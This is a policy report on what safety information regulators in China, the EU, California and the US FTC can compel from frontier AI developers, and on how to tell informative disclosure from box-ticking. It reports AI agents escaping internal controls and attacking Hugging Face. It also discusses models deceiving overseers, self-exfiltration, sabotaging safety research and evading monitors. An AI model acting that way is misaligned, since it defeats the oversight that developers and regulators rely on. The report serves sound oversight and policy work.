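# What safety information regulators can usefully compel from AI developers

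## What can regulators make AI developers disclose?

Compelled disclosure is information that the law requires a company to give to a regulator or the public, on a schedule, after an event or on demand. Banks and drug makers have had to disclose information this way for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, became subject to similar requirements only recently. China introduced its requirements in 2023, and the European Union, California and New York followed with their own laws. These laws differ widely in what they cover, and a company can comply with some of them while revealing little about whether its models are safe.

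The case for such laws starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Customers see the finished chatbot, but the company's staff have also seen the earlier versions, the tests the model failed, and how it behaves when it works on the company's own code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that outsiders usually cannot answer, including how long a model works before a human steps in, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. Companies can also use a model internally well before anyone outside can try it. Anthropic's staff, for instance, used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

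When publication was voluntary, developers left much of this information unpublished. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored the major developers on reports they had submitted themselves. They averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects in use, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

### Alignment-relevant risk

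Some of the information a regulator wants is about how people could misuse a model, for example whether it would help a criminal make a weapon. Alignment-relevant risk is the risk that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend, including deceiving its overseers or escaping their control. In July 2026, OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the start-up Hugging Face. Merken and Scarcella (2026) describe the case in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer.

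The imbalance of knowledge is probably worse for this kind of risk than for misuse. A user or victim outside the company usually knows something about a case of misuse. But if a model misbehaves while doing research inside the company, the only evidence may be in the company's logs, and the damage can take a long time to show. Charnock and colleagues mention models that could manipulate safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or corrupt the training data of their successors.

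### The documents and what they contain

Most disclosure laws refer to a small set of documents and activities. One of these is the evaluation, which is a test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as how well it writes software or carries out machine-learning research. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

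A safety framework is a company-wide document in which a developer explains in advance how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A model report covers one model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards in place. Companies often call the public version a system card. The model report should contain the results of the assessments promised in the framework, so a reader needs both to see whether the developer did what it said it would.

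Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. Some writers limit "internal deployment" to models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that the public can also buy but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or running evaluations, so they define the category by the task. They also point out that a report tied to a product's release can miss internal work that didn't feed into any particular product.

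### Five kinds of legal tool

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. According to Merken and Scarcella, the revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

A duty to file requires a developer to send a document to an agency, usually in confidence, on a schedule or before a product launches. Under SB 53, the same developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

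A duty to report events applies only when something goes wrong. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a duty depends on the developer noticing the event and accepting that it fits the definition.

A regulator can order companies to answer questions, choosing both the companies and the questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The FTC used its section 6(b) authority, which allows studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The European Commission has a comparable power over providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Its requests must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or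 misleading answers.

Officials with the power to inspect or test a model can examine it themselves and depend less on the developer's account. China uses this power routinely. According to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the authorities get access to a model before launch and run their own tests on it.

### China's filing system

China's tests are part of a wider filing process that companies complete with their local internet regulator before releasing generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Developers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 796 at the end of February, according to Digital Policy Alert. Applications that only call on a model already on file follow a lighter local procedure, which 955 had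 completed by October. An application must show users which model it runs on and the filing number.

Bit Wise, working from a 2024 draft of China's national standard, says developers hand over their rules for labelling training data, their list of blocked keywords and their bank of test questions. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), calls for at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. Developers can run these tests themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

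The filing provides almost no information about alignment-relevant risk. Its 31 risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccuracy, but not deception of overseers or escape from control. An earlier text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, which Bit Wise reports included a model's ability to deceive humans and copy itself. The national standard omits that passage. It also covers only services offered to the public, so it doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Developers need approval from China's regulator before launch, which gives it the leverage that many Western advocates of disclosure want, but it uses that leverage mainly to control political content.

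### Who receives the information

A law can require developers to give information to the public, to a regulator, or to an accredited evaluator, an outside body officially approved to test models. Many regimes require different disclosures for different recipients. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the EU AI Act requires public information about training data and copyright policy, while further disclosures, including some on reducing risk, go to governments and to firms that build on the model. Accredited evaluators are mostly still a proposal. The closest existing equivalents are groups such as METR, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR published a report on the risks of using AI models internally at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), which had all let it examine the strongest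 models they were running in-house.

The same document can be useless to one of these recipients and valuable to another. For example, a company might describe how it monitors its coding agents, including what the automated monitors look for, what triggers an alert, and how many alerts reach a human. The company cannot safely publish these details, because an attacker, or possibly a misaligned model, could use them to avoid detection. Without them, the public version states only that monitoring exists, which a developer with a poor monitor could also state. A regulator with the full text can compare it with last quarter's filing and with what rival companies do, though it may have no way to tell whether the monitor works.

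An evaluator with access can test the monitor by attacking it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, as Charnock and colleagues report, discovered several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator in Rein's position can use the technical description to decide where to attack.

An evaluator already inside the company may learn little from a safety framework that makes only general commitments, but a regulator can still use it. Charnock and colleagues argue that published frameworks create a written record which regulators can use if a company's claims later prove incomplete or misleading, and the FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. The share of computing power that a developer gives to its internal models is a harder case. A sharp rise could suggest to a regulator that the company is automating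 its own research, but it could also prompt competitors to speed up, so Charnock and colleagues would keep the detailed figures in confidential reports.

Even when an evaluator has full access, people outside the company may learn little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a developer, assumes that they share all their findings with the company. It lists four options for what the public gets: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The developer might get time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The contract might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, so that only the review's purpose and dates are released. A law that only required an outside review could leave the regulator with little more than that.

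### The gap in US federal law

In the United States, duties written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. Merken and Scarcella reviewed federal law in September 2026 and found no general requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour, deception or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. More general laws do require some disclosures. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, and some federal statutes do the same for industries such as health care and finance.

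Those triggers depend little on what a model was trying to do. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to an outside server during a pre-release test, and staff stop it within the hour. No personal data has leaked, no investor has reason to care, and no customer has ever used the model. On Merken and Scarcella's account, the company may have no clear obligation to make the episode public. Yet it could be the company's most informative event of the year for judging alignment-relevant risk.

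The White House has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as keeping the country on a self-regulatory path. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The terms on which the auditors are hired will determine how much an agency or the public learns of their findings.

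Several bills in Congress would go further. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one from June. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier models in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use, which would cover the case of the model caught in testing. Most of its measures would take 18 months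 to come into effect.

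## What separates an informative disclosure from box-ticking?

Box-ticking is compliance that satisfies the wording of a disclosure law but leaves the reader no better able to judge the risk. For example, a company with badly flawed safeguards might truthfully report that it has a safety team, a written policy and a review process, and those answers might be exactly what the law asks for.

Three questions help to tell box-ticking from information that a regulator can use:

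- Would a developer with inadequate safeguards give a different answer from a developer with adequate ones?
- Can someone other than the developer check the answer?
- Can the recipient act on the answer in time?

These questions are a working tool and have not been established as a reliable test. A developer might say that its staff review the work of its coding agents. Nearly any developer could say so, because someone usually looks at some of the work. If the regulator instead asks what share of last month's sessions a person reviewed, a careless developer would have to report a low figure or lie, and an inspector with access to the logs could catch the lie. But the figure would be of little use if it reached the regulator a year after the agents had finished the work.

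### Putting numbers on an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far an answer ought to change a regulator's mind. It uses a likelihood ratio, which here means how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a developer's safeguards are inadequate than if they are adequate. The regulator starts with the odds that the safeguards are inadequate and multiplies:

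new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the regulator has learned.

Suppose a regulator starts from a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, or odds of 1 to 4. The developer says it has a policy. If 95% of adequate developers and 90% of inadequate ones would say this, the statement multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and the chance of inadequate safeguards falls only to about 19%. Now suppose that an outside body instead runs a test that 90% of adequate developers and 30% of inadequate ones pass. A pass multiplies the original odds by one third, which lowers the chance from 20% to about 8%. These percentages are illustrative, and they also show how much the regulator would learn if the developer failed the test or could not say it had a policy.

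| Evidence | Adequate developers | Inadequate developers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of inadequate safeguards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a policy | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 19% |
| Has no policy | 5% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| Passes the independent test | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Fails the independent test | 10% | 70% | 7 | 64% |

Much of the test's value comes from the fact that a developer can fail it, which would raise the estimate to 64%. The lack of a policy would also be informative, but only until a law makes every developer write one. Adequate and inadequate developers would then all have a policy, so the ratio would be exactly 1. A policy may still be worth requiring for other reasons, such as giving the regulator something to hold the company to.

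Adding more statements to a disclosure doesn't make up for weak evidence. It would take about twenty independent statements as weak as the one about the policy to move the estimate as far as one passed test. In practice the statements wouldn't be independent, because a company that can write one reassuring statement can usually write the others too.

The example also shows why checking matters. Suppose developers run the test themselves, and half of the inadequate ones that fail manage to report a pass, perhaps by rerunning it with easier settings. Then 95% of adequate developers and 65% of inadequate ones report a pass, and a reported pass lowers the estimated chance that a developer is inadequate only to about 15%.

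A real regulator won't know these percentages, but it can still consider how a badly run developer would answer each item on a draft form, then rewrite the items that a well-run developer would answer in much the same way.

### Naming the outcome in advance

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with positive results. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. If the investigators choose the main outcome after the trial, even a useless drug has a fair chance of looking useful. Registration limits that choice because investigators declare their main outcome in advance in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov.

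*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half might have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

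Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparison treatments didn't explain it, since 64% of the newer trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of the older ones. Industry funding also seemed an unlikely cause, because it was common in the newer trials and would tend to produce more positive results. Still, the study can't prove that registration caused the drop. Every trial in the later group had registered and none in the earlier group had, so anything else that changed around 2000, such as a fall in the number of promising heart drugs, could have produced the same pattern. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 of them, found a significant result favouring the treatment on the main outcome in only 33.

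A developer that decides after testing which results to publish has the same freedom that clinical trial investigators had before they registered their trials. Its safety framework could work like a trial registration, but only if it names in advance the tests and the scores that would count as failure. A general promise to test for severe risks lets the developer choose both later.

### Warnings that cover everything

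Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required US public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute studied 50 large companies and found their descriptions typically vague, repetitive and full of boilerplate, according to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*.

Companies may list risks partly to protect themselves legally. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that a risk statement may count as "meaningful cautionary language" under securities law, which can give a company legal protection for its forward-looking statements. This gives the company a reason to list any risk its lawyers can think of, even an unlikely one.

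The risk statements that companies must file do contain some information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues) found that companies facing greater risk disclose more risk factors, and that companies give more of the space to the types of risk they face. Specific wording seems to help too. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used an algorithm to measure how specific each company's statement was, and found that analysts could assess a company's risk better when its statement was more specific.

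These findings are compatible with the complaints about boilerplate. A small difference between risky and safe companies can be clear in data on many companies but hard to see in a single annual report. Regulators of frontier AI have only a handful of developers to compare, so they can't rely on a large sample to reveal weak signals. They would do better to ask for details that a company couldn't copy from a rival's filing. If a developer has to describe each occasion last quarter when a model got round a restriction, with dates and the model's name, it can't just give the general warning that advanced models may behave unexpectedly.

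### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It identifies the hazards, explains what the operator has done about them and gives reasons for accepting the risk that remains. Unlike the confidential incident reports that civil aviation also uses, a safety case can be written before anything goes wrong. It can be a demanding form of disclosure because the company has to show how its evidence supports its conclusion, and a critical reader can challenge that reasoning.

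The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, most probably after fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

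The Review criticised all three organisations, though its conclusions are those of an inquiry, not a court. By its account, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the critical fire hazard, and deliberately didn't tell its customer how much work was unfinished. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also described a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

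The share of hazards still open helps distinguish a good safety case from a bad one, and it takes little expertise to understand. A close reader of the reports could apparently have found it by counting, and the Ministry of Defence had the authority to send the work back. The weakness was more in how the recipients handled what they received than in what the rules required.

Haddon-Cave later broadened the criticism in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), which described military safety cases that consultants had written without visiting the equipment, and at a length that helped justify their invoices. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case. Auditors tended to check that the process had taken place, not whether the argument was any good. He noted that a former railway inspector had already complained to an inquiry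 into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and didn't check what was happening on the ground.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would look for what could go wrong instead of trying to prove that nothing would. He also wanted them to be short, with front-line staff playing a major part in writing them. An AI developer following this advice would involve the engineers who run its monitoring systems and list unsolved problems. The Review also led to a new recipient for safety cases, an independent regulator called the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment and support organisation, names the regulator's creation among the Review's most significant results.

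### The general case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that compelled disclosure regularly fails, citing evidence on loans, medical consent, contracts and many other areas. In one study they cite, 90% of consumers misunderstood how a loan's quoted interest rate relates to its annual percentage rate, the figure meant to summarise the cost of borrowing. In another, only 9% of the decisions doctors discussed with patients met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision-making. When a website put an offer of $1,000 into a software licence to see whether anyone was reading, it took four months and 3,000 downloads before somebody claimed it.

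Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the trouble is inherent in mandated disclosure. Lawmakers have to identify the right information and describe it clearly. Companies then have to interpret the duty correctly, collect the data and present it, often against their own interests. The recipients have to notice the information, understand it and use it well. Success depends on every one of these steps, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect it to be rare. More disclosures can make things worse, because people have limited time to read them.

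Critics of mandatory disclosure also worry that it displaces rules about what companies may do. A disclosure law is politically easier to pass, and lawmakers who have passed one may feel that they have dealt with the problem. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) puts the criticism most strongly, concluding that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

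US securities regulators have been retreating from disclosure too. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, applying its full requirements to fewer companies, and scrapping climate disclosure rules it adopted two years earlier. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) attributes at least some of the backlash to misconceptions about the functions, costs and benefits of disclosure.

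### When disclosure changes decisions

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), the best-known defenders of disclosure, concede much of this. *Full Disclosure* analysed eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. They disagree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about whether better design can fix these problems.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil, Fagotto and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" in which the law produces new information, users change their choices because of it, and companies notice those choices and change what they do. For this to work, the information has to be valuable to users, available when and where they decide, and easy to understand. Disclosure of hospital errors had mostly failed on these grounds. Patients chose hospitals on their doctors' advice, often had little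 choice, and in many cases couldn't get the records.

Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure requirement before users do. According to Fung and colleagues, manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first emissions figures came out. Some may have switched to unlisted chemicals or changed how they estimated their emissions. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish between a policy that has effects, meaning it changes behavior, and one that is effective, meaning the change serves the policy's purpose.

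Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County became the model case. From 1998, restaurants displayed their hygiene inspection grade, an A, B or C, in the window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading, and officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

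The illness finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. It found that a large salmonella outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak subsided. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by about 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grading, and by about 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading policies, they found nearly the same apparent effect as in Los Angeles.

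In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that hospital admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. But they reported that the decline was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Because the outbreak was in Southern California, the second comparison is more informative, and it favours the critics.

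Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customer demand, so grading may have changed what restaurants and diners did without preventing much illness. A letter grade is easy to act on, but its reliability depends on the inspection behind it. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading in practice. In New York, inspectors differed so much from one another that he thought it undermined the reliability of the grades.

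### How far is a regulator like a consumer?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about standard information that the law requires companies to give people who have to make a choice. Much of their evidence concerns borrowers, patients and shoppers facing unfamiliar decisions alone. An AI regulator can hire specialists to read and compare the filings, and it may be able to ask follow-up questions and penalise false answers. The fact that few people read software licences is therefore weak evidence about how well such a regulator could use disclosures.

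In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts of the Wharton School says he thinks that requiring companies to have an accountant certify their financial reports probably reduces fraud, even though it doesn't eliminate it. He also cites large financial institutions' duty to report to the Federal Reserve as a potential success. In both cases an expert examines the information. He offers these as plausible examples and doesn't measure how much fraud or financial instability they prevented.

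Some of the objections still apply to regulators. An agency can overload itself with information as easily as it can overload consumers, especially if it has few technical staff and asks every developer for everything. Fung and colleagues observe that US governments had long collected vast amounts of information about risks for experts to use, but most of it stayed scattered in government files. The Nimrod's safety case went to engineers and a specialist adviser, whose expertise didn't help because they hadn't read the reports.

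Informative disclosure also depends on knowing what to measure. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise policymakers to look for another approach when experts haven't agreed on a metric or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the disclosure system. Their advice concerns disclosure to the public, where people need a common scale to compare products. A regulator can do more with uneven evidence, because it can ask a developer how it ran a test and why it chose that one. But if neither side knows what a good result looks like, a careful regulator won't learn much from the answers.

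Experts don't stop companies from gaming a measure either. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a study of report cards on health-care providers, in which providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients who might lower their scores. An AI developer that reports the number of serious alerts from its monitoring system could similarly raise the threshold for an alert, so that the count fell without any change in the model's behavior. To notice this, the regulator would have to ask for both the threshold and the count every time.

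Confidential filings also shut out the journalists, researchers and competitors who can find things in published information that the agency missed. Weil and colleagues note that such third parties are sometimes better than government at making complex information usable. Confidentiality may be justified for technical details that would help an attacker, but it makes the agency's own staff and deadlines more important. A quarterly report on internal use, for instance, may reach the regulator weeks after the company began using a model. If the agency then takes several months to read it, the developer may have moved on to the next model.

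## What do FTC studies and subpoenas bring to light?

The FTC is the US government's consumer-protection and competition agency. It has no special responsibility for frontier AI, but it can order most companies to answer questions. A 6(b) order requires answers for a study, while a civil investigative demand is an administrative subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony in an investigation of possible violations. The FTC has used both on AI companies, and state attorneys general have also sent them subpoenas. Few of the answers have become public, so outsiders can mostly judge only the questions.

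### How a 6(b) study works

The commissioners start a study by passing a resolution on its subject and voting to issue the orders. According to the FTC, they voted 3-0 in September 2025 to study companion chatbots. The *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating the risks to children.

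The FTC also has to choose which companies to question, and for this study it chose Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions. Approval involves public comment and can take months, so FTC studies often cover nine companies or fewer. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the agency had also picked the firms selectively because it didn't want the study to "last forever".

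Each company then receives the questions and a deadline, which was 45 days in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*. Within 14 days, a company had to identify any question it couldn't answer fully and say who held the missing information. The FTC's (2025) covering letter also asked for a call with staff by 25 September to discuss timing and format. Companies could use such calls to propose narrower questions.

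An official who prepared or supervised the answers had to swear to them. A company could withhold legally privileged material only if it listed each item in a log and explained the legal basis. It had to hand over everything else without redaction. Federal law provides penalties for failing to file a report or filing a false one.

Companies can mark their answers confidential. The FTC must then usually give them ten days' notice before disclosing anything, and it reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. After analysing the answers, the staff write a report for publication.

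### What the FTC asked the chatbot companies

The order contains 23 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions, and most cover the period since January 2022. Some are about money, such as each product's monthly revenue, and others are about the characters that users talk to. Companies had to explain how they design and approve characters, list the 100 most popular, and supply the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for the 25 most popular in each age group.

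The FTC's safety requests are the most useful model for a regulator of frontier AI. The FTC asked how each company tested its product before release, what scores it required, and who approved the release. It also asked how the company looked for harm afterwards, such as whether it used automated classifiers, human reviewers or a complaints system. The table applies two of the tests from the previous section to five of these requests.

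| What the FTC asked for | Would a company with inadequate safeguards answer differently? | Could the FTC check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules and policies | Probably not | Yes, but only that the policies exist |
| The scores required for release, and who approved it | Yes, if it set none or ignored them | Yes, from dated documents |
| Safeguards it considered, with reasons for rejecting any | Often, in the reasons | Partly, from test results and staff messages |
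| Each harmful output it had identified | Only if it was looking for them | Partly, from users' complaints |
| Concerns raised by staff | Probably | Partly, from current and former staff |

The request for release thresholds is probably the strongest of the five. A company that set a passing score in March and lowered it before releasing the product in May would have trouble justifying the change. The FTC defined "document" to include drafts and workplace chat messages, which makes it harder for a company to invent a threshold afterwards.

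In responses to the request about rejected safeguards, the number of rejections is a poor guide to how careful a company is. A conscientious company may test twenty safeguards and reject fifteen, while a careless one that never considered any has nothing to report. The reasons reveal more about a company's priorities, since it may have rejected a safeguard because it didn't work or because it reduced the time people spent in the app.

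A company's list of harmful outputs will also be short if it doesn't look for them. The FTC partly dealt with this by asking how each company detects harm and how many complaints it receives every month. A company with thousands of complaints but few identified harms would stand out.

Press reports may have prompted the request for staff concerns. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners, on reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users. Internal warnings are hard to fake and often specific. But some managers who expect a regulator to collect these warnings may discourage staff from writing them down.

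The order touches on alignment only indirectly. Companies that had built their own models had to describe how they trained, tested and red-teamed them (attacked them to find weaknesses). The FTC's list of possible safeguards also includes "alignment training". A full answer from OpenAI about the model behind ChatGPT could therefore cover tests for deception, but the public can't tell whether its answer did.

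The order's definitions exclude much of what a regulator would need to judge alignment-relevant risk. A "user" is a person in the United States who visits the product through an app or browser, and an "output" is something the product communicates to that user. A model working inside the company that misled a researcher or switched off a monitor would not have produced an "output". The order covers companion products in development as well as those on sale, but not a model that the company keeps for its own research.

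### How long a study takes, and what the public sees

Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years. He expected to release the chatbot report "sometime next year", or roughly 16 to 27 months after the orders went out. He said the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving. The FTC has published the resolution and the questions, but no findings yet.

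An earlier study was quicker, taking a week less than a year. The FTC (2024) sent orders about investments and partnerships in generative AI on 24 January 2024. On 17 January 2025, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on deals between the largest cloud-computing companies and AI developers. This study was quicker perhaps because contracts are easier to collect and compare than the ways companies test chatbots.

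That report described the deals to the public in general terms, including the cloud companies' rights to a share of developers' revenue and to some influence over their decisions. A similar report on chatbots might explain that several unnamed companies rejected a safeguard because it reduced use. This would help lawmakers write rules, but it wouldn't help a parent choose a chatbot or an outside researcher judge a particular developer. FTC staff will know which company gave which answer.

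Every request in the order has a timing problem, because a company can release several new models in the roughly two years between the questions and the report. Ferguson said he was worried about publishing a report on an industry that had changed since the study began. FTC staff can read the answers as they arrive, but in June Ferguson still wanted to understand the chatbot market before suing companies, and said, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement."

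### Civil investigative demands and the courts

A civil investigative demand can go further than a 6(b) order because it can compel people to testify. A lawyer can ask an executive why the company overrode a failed test, then follow up on an evasive answer. The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may violate.

The two powers overlap in practice. The resolution behind the chatbot study authorised every kind of compulsory process available to the FTC, and Ferguson said the answers would inform the agency's enforcement strategy. A company responding to a 6(b) order therefore has reason to write its answers as though an enforcement lawyer will read them.

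A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel a civil investigative demand, and these petitions are normally public. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually defer to the agency. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned FTC orders for special reports, the Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information. The agency doesn't have to show first that the company probably broke the law.

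Judges sometimes block FTC demands for information. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the FTC had probably issued it in retaliation for the group's speech. Most disputes are about how many documents a company has to search and how quickly, and they can delay an answer for months.

### The October 2026 demands

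The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*) that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had issued the subpoenas and that they concerned possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

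OpenAI said safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the press reports.

Accounts of when the investigation began differ slightly. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that the FTC dated it to the summer. A senior official told the New York Post on 30 September that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If it did, the attack can't have prompted the inquiry, though the demands that followed included questions about safety incidents.

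The FTC had also planned to question senior executives. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On the same day, Anthropic was presenting its planned stock-market listing to investors. The company had warned in its listing documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

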